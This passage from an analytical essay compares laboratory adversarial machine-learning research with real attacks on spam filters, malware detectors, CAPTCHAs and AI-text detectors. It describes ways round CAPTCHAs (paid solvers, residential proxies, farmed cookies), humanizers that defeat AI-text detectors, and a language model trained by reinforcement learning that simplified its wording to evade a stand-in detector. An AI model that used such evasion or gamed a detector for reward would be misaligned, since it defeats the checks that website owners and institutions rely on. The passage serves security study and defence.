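These agents mostly use familiar methods. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said attackers were still going after known weaknesses that nobody had fixed, only faster and on a larger scale. For now the agents' tools also leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch, but Google expects them to become stealthier.

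### A continuing cost for both sides

Neither side dominates malware detection as a whole. Defenders are well ahead at recognising widespread malicious files, and they stay ahead by continually retraining classifiers, updating rules and paying people to check alarms. Attackers have to keep changing their files and replacing certificates and stolen accounts. AI has added expenses for attackers and work for defenders. Google regards the price of powerful models as one of the main obstacles for attackers. Some now steal access, leaving their victims with bills of as much as $1 million. After two software fixes in October 2026, security researchers had to check hundreds of supposed attacks that people had generated with language models, and these didn't work.

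Someone could reasonably reply that attackers are winning, because companies buy these products to keep intruders out and intruders keep getting in. On this view, the 99.9% scores cover a part of the contest that serious attackers have mostly abandoned. The security company Semperis polled 1,200 IT and security professionals. Of those whose organisations had been ransomware victims, 69% reported more than one successful attack within a year (CBS News, *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*). Google counted 22 attacks in August 2026 on flaws that had no fix yet, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025.

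The poll is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 69% excludes every organisation that kept ransomware out altogether. It also doesn't show how often a malware detector scanned the attackers' files and passed them, rather than never scanning them or being switched off. But the objection is right that a product's detection rate is a poor guide to a company's chance of avoiding an intrusion.

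The defenders' lead on files could also shrink, because it depends heavily on vendors seeing a malicious file on one computer before it reaches most others. If language models could reliably write a different working program for every victim, vendors would lose much of that advantage and have to rely more on what programs do after they start.

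## What happened to CAPTCHAs on live websites

Most attackers on live websites never needed a program that could read distorted letters, because they could pay people about a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA to do it. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied this trade as customers and as workers, and interviewed the owner of one solving service, whom they call Mr. E.

Motoyama and colleagues argue that programs had mostly lost by 2010, because websites could change a puzzle before a program that solved it had paid for itself. In December 2009, a blog reported that somebody had written a program to solve reCAPTCHA's puzzles. The researchers found that it solved 18% of the puzzles then in use, but reCAPTCHA had changed them by late January. Websites could often detect such a program from a change in the overall share of correct answers, and many forums blocked a network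 address after five to seven failures. Mr. E, who had tried using such programs, called it "a big waste of time". The researchers estimated that a $10,000 program with 30% accuracy would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than hiring people.

### A thousand puzzles for a dollar

A typical sale involved two linked websites, one for customers and one for workers. When a program that opened Gmail accounts in bulk met a CAPTCHA, it sent the picture to a service called DeCaptcher, which charged $2 per 1,000 puzzles. DeCaptcher passed the picture to its partner site, PixProfit, where a worker typed the answer and earned $1 per 1,000. The answer then went back to the program, which entered it on Gmail's form.

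Motoyama and colleagues bought answers from eight CAPTCHA-solving services over about five months, using puzzles from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. The services charged between $1 and $20 per 1,000 answers. Half of the answers came back within 14 seconds, and most of the services got about seven in eight right. The largest service, Antigate, solved at least 27 puzzles a second, which implied that 400 to 500 people were available at once. The researchers estimated that the industry could solve around a million puzzles a day.

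Competition kept pushing down wages for solving CAPTCHAs, from as much as $10 per 1,000 in 2007 to typically $0.75 in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. Someone who solved one every 12 seconds at the 2010 rate would have earned about 22 cents an hour.

Changing the type of puzzle didn't stop the workers for long. Microsoft put Asirra, the test with cats and dogs, on one of its sites in December 2009. Five weeks later, DeCaptcher was selling Asirra answers for $4 per 1,000. Its workers solved 46.5% of the puzzles in the researchers' version and typically took 39 seconds. They did worse than on text CAPTCHAs, but a customer could try again after a wrong answer.

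### What a small charge can stop

These CAPTCHAs did establish that a human was present, as they were designed to. But the websites had wanted to prevent bulk registrations, and the test had come to do little more than add about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each attempt.

Such a charge stops anyone who expects to earn less, so spamming a blog that hardly anyone reads may no longer be worthwhile. For email, Motoyama and colleagues used Kanich and colleagues' figures from the Storm botnet to estimate that each message earned a spammer about $0.00001. At $1 per 1,000 puzzles, a spammer would recover the cost of a new account after 100 messages. They warn that this estimate is very rough, partly because the Storm campaign didn't use webmail accounts.

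By the same calculation, a spammer who passes the CAPTCHA still loses money if the provider shuts down the account before the hundredth message. Google was already asking for confirmation by text message when several sign-ups came from one network address. Motoyama and colleagues heard that Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, had become hard to buy at any price. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that text-message confirmation was much more effective than the CAPTCHA.

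Prices have barely changed since 2010. Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues found in *C-FRAME* that solving services charged about $1 to $4 per 1,000 for modern CAPTCHAs, including some that show no puzzle. xpay's *CapSolver Pricing* (2026), a copy of one company's May 2026 price list, gives $0.80 for reCAPTCHA v2, $1 for v3 and $1.20 for Turnstile, a rival check from Cloudflare. AIMultiple gives a higher typical price of $2.99 for v2. After inflation, the cheapest services cost less than they did in 2010.

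Nguyen and colleagues also recorded what customers were trying to do. Modern services have to send the worker's software the customer's target website, so the researchers wrote a program that posed as workers on two services for 92 days. It captured 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 websites. About 60% targeted Twitter, mostly to create bot accounts. Other customers wanted tickets for a Taylor Swift concert in Brazil, visa appointments, or legal settlement payments they weren't entitled to. At $1 to $4 per 1,000, all the requests would have cost between about $430 and $1,700.

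### From puzzles to risk scores

Google began to rely less on puzzles in 2013 and 2014. Its reCAPTCHA v2 asks visitors to tick a box labelled "I'm not a robot" and shows them pictures only if something about the visit looks suspicious. Later systems often show no puzzle at all. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the main services all work in roughly the same way:

1. The web page loads a script from the CAPTCHA service, which records how the visitor behaves.
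2. The script sends this record to the service, along with the answer to any puzzle.
3. The service calculates a risk score and gives the visitor's browser a token, a string of characters that stands for the result.
4. The browser submits the token with the form. The website's server sends it to the service with a secret key and gets back the score or a verdict.

With reCAPTCHA v3, the website receives a score and chooses its own threshold, much as an email provider does with a spam filter. The browser never handles the score, so a dishonest visitor can't edit it. Google's tokens also expire after two minutes.

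| Check | What it observes | What an attacker has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 (2014) | Mouse movements, cookies and browser details, sometimes followed by a puzzle | A browser with a believable history, or an answer to the puzzle |
| reCAPTCHA v3 (2018) | Behaviour and browser details, with no puzzle | Believable behaviour on every visit |
| Turnstile (2022) | Browser details, plus a small calculation that the browser does in the background | A browser that looks genuine, plus computing time |
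| Private Access Tokens | A cryptographic statement that the device is real and unmodified | A real device |

An attacker can easily make one visit look ordinary. Doing this ten thousand times is harder, because the visits also have to look unrelated to each other, and the service can compare them across many websites. Google product manager Zhen (2026) says in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* that Google's system protects over 14 million domains.

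Kiến Thức's *Vì sao CAPTCHA liên tục bắt tìm đèn giao thông?* reports that Plesner and colleagues' program needed an average of 8.38 picture puzzles to get past reCAPTCHA v2, but only 2.71 when the researchers added data from a real browsing session. The researchers also had to keep changing their network address. Plesner told Live Science (*Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*) that solving many puzzles from a single address led to harder puzzles or a complete loss of access.

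Attackers have found ways to lower these costs too. By 2016, researchers had shown that someone could build up legitimate cookies in bulk and use them to pass the checkbox every time. Solving services now let the customer and the worker share a network address and browser details, so that they look like one visitor. Some services encourage workers to build up Google account histories, which improves the workers' scores. Attackers can also rent residential proxies, which route traffic through ordinary home connections, so that each address makes only one or two requests a day.

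### Vouching for the device

Attestation relies on evidence that is harder to fake than mouse movements. Apple's Private Access Tokens show a website that a request comes from a genuine device without revealing whose it is. United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* reports that Cloudflare already uses these tokens to let Safari users skip CAPTCHAs.

To see how this could raise an attacker's costs, suppose each phone can vouch for ten new accounts a day, and a second-hand phone costs $50 and lasts a year. A thousand accounts would then cost about $14 in phones, compared with around $1 for a thousand solved puzzles. Without the daily limit, one phone could vouch for any number of accounts, and the cost per account would fall to almost nothing. A website that can't tell devices apart can't enforce such a limit, so the device's maker or whoever issues the tokens has to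 do it.

### Two accounts from 2026

United Nations University's computing centre built a program from a modified browser and an AI model that reads images, then tested it on the university's own websites. The program passed Turnstile on a contact form at the first attempt, with no visible challenge. On another site it solved reCAPTCHA v2's picture grids in a few rounds, and sometimes its browser looked convincing enough that no grid appeared. But it sometimes failed and had to restart. Too many quick solutions from one address also led to harder puzzles or a block, and the university calls this kind of tracking "currently the most effective defense".

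The university also argues that the price of solving CAPTCHAs no longer protects websites, because an open model can run on a laptop with no fee per puzzle. That seems right for picture grids. If a laptop drawing 100 watts took 30 seconds per puzzle, a thousand puzzles would use about 17 cents of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Solving them would take more than eight hours, though, and the attacker would still need enough network addresses.

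hCaptcha (2026), a company that sells CAPTCHAs, reaches a very different conclusion. It says that its puzzles remain effective because it quickly changes or discards any that programs start to solve more often. It reports that total attack volume regularly falls by 70% to 90% after a website installs its paid product.

Both the university and hCaptcha have an interest in their conclusions, since the university's staff built the program and were arguing that websites should replace CAPTCHAs, while hCaptcha was advertising its product. The university doesn't report how many times it ran the program or how often the program succeeded, and it tested only its own sites, which may have been less strict than a ticket seller's. It also claims that similar tools can deal with reCAPTCHA v3, but reports no test of that. Some details also need checking. For example, the university dates a joint outage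 at Google and Cloudflare to 2026, but hCaptcha lists its own post about the outage under June 2025.

hCaptcha has not published the data behind its figure. It doesn't say how many websites it counted, how it identified attacks, or how many attackers got through unnoticed. Websites also tend to buy protection when attacks are unusually heavy, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. And the figure covers the whole product, including background checks, so it can't show how much the puzzles contributed.

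The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because a CAPTCHA that lets a program submit one form can still make a million submissions too expensive or too conspicuous. The university tested whether a program could get a form through, while hCaptcha measured something closer to whether the check prevents submissions on a large scale.

### A hand in front of the camera

In June 2026, Google began trying a reCAPTCHA challenge that uses hand gestures. According to Google Cloud's *Hand gesture verification*, visitors record one or more videos of a hand making gestures, and software extracts 21 coordinates from the knuckles. Google says that it deletes the videos after the check, doesn't record sound and doesn't link the videos to a person's identity. Help Net Security's *Forget traffic lights, Google's reCAPTCHA may ask for hand gestures* (2026) reported the feature on 19 June,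 and Android Authority's *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (2026) describes it as a test.

Within weeks, testers had reportedly passed the check with a stock photograph instead of a live hand, according to Tom's Hardware. Google could probably make that harder by checking more carefully for real movement. But it still offers picture and sound puzzles to people who can't make the gestures. An attacker who can get one of those puzzles doesn't need to pass the gesture check, and programs can already solve picture grids. Removing the puzzles would shut out people who can't use a camera or move their hands easily.

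### Which part attackers defeated

Puzzles no longer protect valuable websites from attackers. Programs solve the familiar picture grids, and attackers can pay a person less than a cent to solve almost any puzzle that a website could reasonably give its visitors. New puzzles don't stop paid workers, though hCaptcha may well be right that they confuse AI models for a while.

The wider system has held up better than the puzzles themselves, although the evidence is patchy. Searles, Prapty and Tsudik conclude in *Understanding reCAPTCHAv2 via a Large-Scale Live User Study* that reCAPTCHA v2 offers "practically no security". That is fair for a website that relies on the checkbox and the pictures alone. But the university's program and Plesner's both ran into limits on how often they could use the same network address, and neither group was trying to sell the system, which makes their reports more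 credible. These limits reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make, and a website can combine them with text messages, payment checks or a cap on what new accounts can do.

There is no public figure for how many unwanted visitors get through this system. Nguyen and colleagues counted requests for solutions, but the workers they imitated never see whether the website accepts a solution. The requests do show that attackers expected solutions to be worth paying for, so the system doesn't keep everyone out.

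### From "human or machine?" to "permitted or not?"

A test that separates people from programs lets in workers paid to solve CAPTCHAs, whom the website would like to stop. It also blocks AI agents that a shop may want to let in, such as one buying shoes for its owner.

In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which lets website owners write rules for people, bots and agents. Zhen says the rules can depend on a visitor's risk score, the type of automation and the identity of the agent. A shop might let a known shopping agent place orders but stop it from opening accounts.

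For this to work, agents have to identify themselves. Under Web Bot Auth, one standard in development, the agent signs each request with a private key and the website checks the signature against a public directory, according to the technical blog ice-ice-bear (2026). As with authenticated email, the website still has to decide whether to trust the signer, and an honest company's agent could be working for a dishonest customer.

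Agents can leave out the signature and pose as ordinary visitors. People don't sign their requests either, so a website still has to use risk scores to guess which unsigned visitors are people. hCaptcha accuses some companies that make browser agents of hiding them with the same methods criminals use, and reports that Amazon sent the AI company Perplexity cease-and-desist letters over its Comet browser. hCaptcha sells software for detecting such agents, so it benefits if websites worry about them.

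For suspicious visits, Google has added a challenge that requires scanning a QR code with a phone. Zhen says that it should make automated fraud "economically unviable". If the challenge only proved that a person was present, attackers could pay a solving service a fraction of a cent to have a worker pass it. Its protection would have to come from requiring a phone, which costs more than a few seconds of a worker's time and which Google can recognise if it is used too often.

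### What visitors pay

Searles and colleagues estimate that people have spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA v2, which they value at $6.1 billion in unpaid wages. This is a rough guess. It implies 512 billion sessions of just under six seconds each, a count that seems to be based on 100 million reCAPTCHA users a day since 2010, although v2 didn't appear until 2014.

Their own measurements, from the 13-month study described earlier, are more reliable because people met the CAPTCHA without knowing that anyone was studying them. Afterwards, 40% of those who answered a survey called the picture puzzles annoying or very annoying, compared with under 10% for the checkbox. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, the pictures scored 58 and the checkbox 78. Nearly all the users were students at a school of computer science, so the general public would probably find the puzzles harder.

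Some people fail CAPTCHAs or give up on them. United Nations University cites a test of text CAPTCHAs in which people mistyped 8.66% of first attempts, and nearly 30% when capital letters mattered. It also describes a sign-up form that 48% of visitors completed with a CAPTCHA and 64% completed after the owner replaced it with invisible checks. That was one website in 2011, but if it lost anything like a quarter of its potential customers, the CAPTCHA cost the owner far more than it cost a spammer. Picture grids also exclude many blind people, and small tiles and sliders are difficult for anyone with a tremor.

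Risk scores save most visitors this trouble, but they require services to collect more personal information, including cookies and browsing history. The university reports that France's data protection authority found reCAPTCHA's collection excessive. People who avoid tracking may get more puzzles, since a browser with no history looks more like a bot. The gesture check also needs a camera, and Privacy Guides' *Google Wants to Scan Your Hand for its reCAPTCHA* (2026) points out that users cannot verify that Google deletes the videos.

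Attestation reveals less about a person's behaviour, but it requires an approved device. United Nations University warns that it excludes Linux users and people with older or custom-built machines, and gives Apple and Google a say in who can use the web easily. Android Authority reports that reCAPTCHA now requires Google Play Services on Android phones, which some people remove for privacy. A website that requires this kind of evidence will turn these people away even if their behaviour looks human.

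## How laboratory attacks compare with attacks seen in practice

While researchers were teaching programs to read CAPTCHAs, most attackers were paying people to type the answers. Laboratory and criminal methods have differed elsewhere too. In many experiments on neural networks, researchers calculate a gradient to find the small changes to an item that would lower its score fastest. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that criminals do the same and couldn't confirm a single case. Their team included employees of Meta and the security company Norton, so they could describe detectors that outsiders rarely see.

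### Three cases from industry

Facebook checks for spam in four stages. It checks whether a program is doing the posting, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's, and finally whether the content breaks the rules. Most experiments attack a content detector by itself. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which stage caught them, and Facebook may respond to the same post by removing it, showing a CAPTCHA or waiting. An attacker who sends thousands of test posts in a short time will probably fail at the first stage, because the posts look automated. Laboratory attacks would therefore be hard to carry out on Facebook, but Apruzzese and colleagues don't report how much spam gets past all four stages, so we can't tell from this case how well the defence works.

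They also examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 it checked hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that someone might have altered to fool the detector. The others were just unlike its training data, for example because a company had a new logo. The attackers behind the 100 pages had used simple methods, such as restyling the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) or cropping it (20). Spammers had used similar tricks against software that reads text in images.

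Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell for certain from a finished page how the attacker made it. A more serious limitation is that their sample contains only pages that the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had calculated a really good disguise, the detector would have confidently scored the page as harmless, and analysts would never have seen it.

The remaining case was a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages, without changing how they looked, to get them past seven detectors. Four teams got every page past every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by its number of queries, and by that measure the winners' attack took the least. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, while the person who came third, with 608 queries, had finished by day 12. The winners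 had deliberately waited to see how others were doing, so 42 days overstates their work. Still, a criminal who could send unlimited queries would have no reason to spend extra weeks just to use 288 fewer. The contestants also saw an exact score for every page, which is more feedback than a phisher normally gets.

### What experiments assume about attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images as test material, while 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only a fifth tested a real system. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues added that just three of the papers gave the cost of an attack in dollars. One of the team, Anderson, had already described this divide while at Microsoft, where he had helped to test the company's systems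 by attacking them. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021), he said that ordinary controls on who can access a system still did the most to protect its models.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI what outsiders could reach in their systems. Only 4.1% reported that outsiders had the access needed for an attack that requires full knowledge of the model, while 34.6% reported enough access for an attack in which the attacker submits items and sees the results.

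Grosse and colleagues argue that published attacks also assume unrealistic numbers of queries. Eight of the 11 attacks they compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but fewer than 5% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most allowed no queries, allowed fewer than 100, or set no limit. However, an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows a million, and about a quarter of respondents allowed more than 1,000, so the mismatch is smaller than the 5% figure suggests.

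The survey found a clearer mismatch for poisoning. Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data, while 72% of respondents said that outsiders had no access to theirs. Some of those companies, however, collect data from public sources, which an attacker could tamper with first. Nelson and colleagues' attack on SpamBayes needed only 1% of the training messages, and outsiders write most of a spam filter's training data.

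Only 14% of the respondents worked for cybersecurity companies, so the results describe AI products in general better than they describe detectors. Mail providers have to accept messages from strangers, and antivirus vendors sell to anyone, so spam filters and antivirus products are among the more exposed systems in the survey.

### Whether most companies need robust models

Engineers call a model robust if attackers can't easily manipulate its output. Training such a model can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and it is usually less accurate on ordinary items. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a 2025 AI ethics conference paper by Raff, Benaroch and Farris, argues that most companies don't yet need a robust model.

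They compare the expected harm from the two kinds of model. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of items that are attacks, *c<sub>n</sub>* the cost of an ordinary error and *c<sub>a</sub>* the cost of an attacker's success. Every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, while the robust model makes errors at the same rate on attacks as on everything else. Leaving aside the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if the accuracy it gives up is less than

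$$z=\frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n+p\,c_a}$$

In an example from Raff and colleagues, the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of items are attacks. If all errors cost the same, a robust model can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. If an attacker's success costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, their formula allows a loss of 8.7 points. They acknowledge that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves a loan abroad. A bank could therefore accept their formula and still reject their advice, though they do recommend that banks and governments take robustness seriously.

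Raff and colleagues reviewed eight publicised attacks and found robust models most useful in two situations: after a break-in has exposed the company's data, or when customers receive a copy of the model that they can take apart, as with Cylance's antivirus product. For everyone else, they suggest cheaper precautions, such as requiring registration before anyone can use the model, retraining it regularly and checking a random sample of its decisions by hand. They call the attack on Cylance's product a rediscovery of the good-word attack on spam filters, which Lowd and Meek had published 14 years earlier. Malware authors generally have an easier option, since ready-made tools can hide a file's contents without machine learning.

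They seem too confident in rating poisoning as unrealistic or impractical for the average company. They found no real cases of an outsider with limited knowledge poisoning a model, but spammers have repeatedly tried to mislead Gmail's filter with false reports. Although Google isn't an average company, any service that learns from its users' reports is open to the same kind of attack.

### Three replies

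Simple tactics may be common only because they still work. Raff and colleagues concede this, and expect attacks based on machine learning to eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security. Image spam supports their view, since spammers began sending pictures in huge numbers only once filters were handling text well. Some attackers may also have the skill for harder methods. Stein, Chen and Mangla describe opponents with plenty of money and skilled full-time staff in *Facebook Immune System*.

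Defenders also study mainly the attacks they catch. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports, and got only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but an attack that succeeds unnoticed produces no report. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both repeat that nobody has identified a real attacker who computes gradients, but both cite Apruzzese and colleagues for it, so they are not independent confirmation. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker can also do without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best.

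The remaining reply is that AI tools make sophisticated attacks cheaper. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part for criminals was building a tool that produces varied attacks without leaving an obvious mark on them, not calculating a disguise. Language models might now do much of that engineering. Criminals have already profited from using AI against a detector. Raff and colleagues describe a fraud in which attackers animated stolen photographs to pass a Chinese tax office's face recognition and obtained $77 million through false invoices. So far, though, the AI agents Google has observed mostly use familiar methods faster.

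These replies weaken any forecast based on what attackers do today, but they don't show that gradient attacks are already common. A company with limited staff still has good reason to deal first with the attacks it can see.

### The three contests compared

The gap in this table is the time from an experiment's publication to the first known use of its method outside the laboratory. If the predicted result hasn't happened, the gap runs to the latest evidence. The dates are rough because attackers may have used a method long before anyone reported it.

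| Contest | What experiments predicted | What happened in use | How long the gap lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Innocent words would get spam past filters that read the text, and poisoning would make filters useless | Spammers added words by 2003, but large providers kept nearly all bulk spam out. Some spammers later tried poisoning | More than 20 years so far for added words; about 9 years for poisoning (2008 to 2017) |
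| Malware | Altered files would get past learned detectors | Researchers got past Cylance, but products stop over 99% of widespread files. Many intruders avoid the detector | About 6 years, from early experiments in 2013 to the Cylance bypass in 2019; no confirmed criminal use of gradients |
| CAPTCHAs | Programs would learn to solve the puzzles | Attackers paid people to solve them. Programs later solved picture grids too | At least 7 years, from the program that read EZ-Gimpy in 2003 to 2010, when people were still the cheaper choice |

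Experiments overstated the danger to spam filters, mostly because they left out the sender's reputation and how quickly large providers learn to block new spam. Experiments that tested only programs understated the danger to CAPTCHAs, because attackers could already buy correct answers from human solvers for a fraction of a cent each. Malware experiments correctly showed that a determined attacker could disguise a malicious file, but many intruders did not need a malicious file.

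### Five explanations for the outcomes

Feedback explains attackers' success against malware detectors better than it explains their success against spam filters or CAPTCHAs. Malware authors can test files in private on their own copy of the product, and vendors moved part of their detectors to their own servers partly to prevent this. Feedback explains attackers' success against CAPTCHAs least well, even though a bot's operator sees at once whether an answer was right. The workers whom attackers paid to solve the puzzles didn't need to learn from failed attempts, because they could already do what the test asked.

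Much of what happened to CAPTCHAs can be explained by how expensive each signal was to fake. Puzzle answers were cheap to buy, and puzzles failed. Checks that depend on network addresses and phones have held up better, and fresh ones cost attackers more. Sender reputation played a similar part in spam, but Graham's filter did very well by learning from the words in his own mail, so expense doesn't fully explain what worked there. The explanation fits malware least well. Harmful behaviour is hard for a malicious program to avoid, yet an intruder with a stolen password has no signal to fake, because the login is real.

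False positives limit how strict a defender can be. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, say that companies tune phishing detectors to raise few false alarms, so the detectors miss many phishing pages. They showed 126 people, including IT experts, some of the pages that had got past a commercial detector, and the best ones fooled most of them, experts included. The need to avoid false positives best explains why attacks get past CAPTCHAs, since the puzzles had to stay easy enough for nearly every visitor. It is least useful for explaining missed malware. Antivirus vendors can tolerate hardly any false positives, but in the 2026 tests several products flagged almost no harmless files and still stopped nearly all the malicious ones.

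The two kinds of email attack differ sharply in how much the attacker earns from each success. Bulk spammers earn too little per message to put much work into any one of them, while invoice fraudsters earn enough to justify the effort. The attacker's costs also matter. CAPTCHAs failed even though a new account is worth very little to a spammer, because getting a CAPTCHA solved cost even less.

Detectors also depend on labels, the verdicts on past items that they learn from. In *You Can't Just Turn the Crank*, a 2018 talk, the Facebook engineer Freeman named obtaining good labels as one of the main difficulties in fighting abuse. The best evidence that labels matter comes from spam. Hotmail's volunteers let Microsoft retrain its filters quickly, and spammers thought dishonest labels were worth the effort, since they tried to mislead Gmail with them. The point applies least to CAPTCHAs, because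 even if a website had known immediately which visitors were paid workers, it could not have designed a puzzle that stopped them and admitted everyone else.

### What three cases can establish

These three cases show that laboratory results don't always predict how well a detector works in practice. Large providers have succeeded against bulk spam even though researchers have repeatedly beaten the text classifiers in spam filters. A CAPTCHA can work as designed and still not protect the website.

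Three contests are too few to show which of the five explanations is right. Suppose each explanation only had to predict which side would come out ahead in each contest. Three contests have eight possible sets of results, so a random guess would get all three right one time in eight. With five such guesses, the chance that at least one gets everything right is 1 − (7/8)<sup>5</sup>, or 49%. The five explanations were more likely to fit than random guesses, because people proposed them after seeing the results.

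The contests also affected each other. Spammers sent mail from computers infected with malware and paid for CAPTCHA solutions to open email accounts. Google runs Gmail, reCAPTCHA and the malware scanner on most Android phones. A change in one contest could therefore change the outcome of another. A cause that all three share, such as a few companies seeing much of the world's traffic, doesn't show up as a difference between them.

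Comparisons within one contest are more useful because they involve the same companies and many of the same detectors. For example, a provider's filters stop nearly all bulk spam but miss some invoice fraud. But invoice fraud is more profitable than bulk spam, leaves fewer reports to learn from and may come from a supplier's real account, so the explanations based on profit, labels and signals that are hard to fake all predict this result.

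## Contests between AI generators and AI detectors

Detecting text written by a language model is the contest between AI systems that most resembles spam filtering. But unlike a spammer, a student who hands in a generated essay has nothing to sell, and so can use almost any wording.

### Detecting generated text

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 642 abstracts of research articles in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three more versions of each abstract, two by rewriting it and one by writing a new abstract from the article. Then they ran everything through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" that rewrites generated text so that detectors classify it as human writing. The table shows the share each detector flagged.

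| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–15 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–25 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Light rewrites of the 2013–15 abstracts | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| New abstracts written from the 2013–15 articles | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| All the model's versions from 2013–15, after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% |

There were 306 original abstracts from 2013–15, so a result of zero is consistent with a true false positive rate of up to about 1%. The second row doesn't measure the false positive rate, because some researchers were using language models by 2023. Pangram flagged 26.6% of the recent theology abstracts and 2.1% of the chemistry ones. Abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tend to score higher, but Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013–15, so theologians' vocabulary alone can't explain the difference.

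The worst result for a university is the contrast between light rewriting and humanizing. In the 2023–25 sample, Pangram flagged 80.1% of the light rewrites and 3.4% of the humanized texts. It was therefore about 24 times as likely to flag an author who had a model polish their own abstract as one who used a humanizer. (The "light" rewrites went beyond correcting grammar, since the instructions asked for better prose that sounded more human.)

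Both detectors also had very low false positive rates on admissions essays from before ChatGPT, according to *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). GPTZero's rate rose roughly tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and less confident verdicts as flagging the essay as AI-written. They couldn't measure how many generated essays either detector missed, because they didn't know which later applicants had used AI.

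Humanizers vary widely in how well they evade detectors. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) examined 11 commercial humanizers that a public leaderboard had run on 33 generated texts in October 2026. Seven commercial detectors then estimated the probability that a person had written each result. Nine of the humanizers averaged 60% or more, and the best reached 96%. The lowest, at 13%, was "undetectable-ai", apparently the same product whose output nearly always evaded Pangram and GPTZero in tests by Karr and colleagues. The two sets of tests used different texts, settings and detectors, and the detectors may also have learned to recognise the tool's output in the meantime. An evasion rate describes only how one version of a humanizer performed against one version of a detector.

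Humanizers also damage the text. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped a number, a name or a quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained one. Graham expected spammers to suffer this kind of loss when they disguised their messages. Humanizers seem able to avoid it, because a free one kept at least 97% of the numbers and names in another set of texts, and the commercial tools that evaded detectors best didn't clearly do more damage than the others.

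Wang and colleagues ran five further detectors on 92 passages from US government agencies. Each passage had a human original, a version by a language model, and humanized versions of the model's text. Two of the detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, measure how predictable a text is to another language model, on the theory that generated text is more predictable. Their AUROC on the model's versions was 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. On versions by models from 2026, both scored below 0.4, so they rated the human text as more machine-like more often than not. They failed even though the models had been instructed to write stereotypical AI prose. In a benchmark cited in the paper, the same two methods caught over 90% of text that a model had generated directly, but at most 31% of human text that a model had rewritten.

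RADAR, whose designers trained it against a paraphrasing program, scored 0.72 on the unhumanized versions and 0.65 on the humanized ones. Training against one paraphraser had given it little protection against another. The best of the five was Jev, a general-purpose model that assigns probabilities to a list of options. The researchers asked it who had written each text, and it scored 0.94 and 0.86 on the same two sets, but at its ordinary threshold it labeled 24% of the human passages as AI.

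Attackers can also train a generator to evade detectors. *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which makes an output more likely the more reward it earns. A stand-in detector supplied the reward. The model's evasion rate became high, mainly because its language became simpler. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, simple wording was the *X* that raised the score without serving the goal. *StealthRL* (2026) assumes no access to the detector beyond its confidence score, which many public detectors display.

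### Deepfakes that people shared

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that software has generated or altered, often to imitate a real person. Deepfake detectors have done very well in the laboratory. The survey *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists a detector with an AUROC of around 99% on two standard collections, but about 80% on WildDeepfake, a harder collection.

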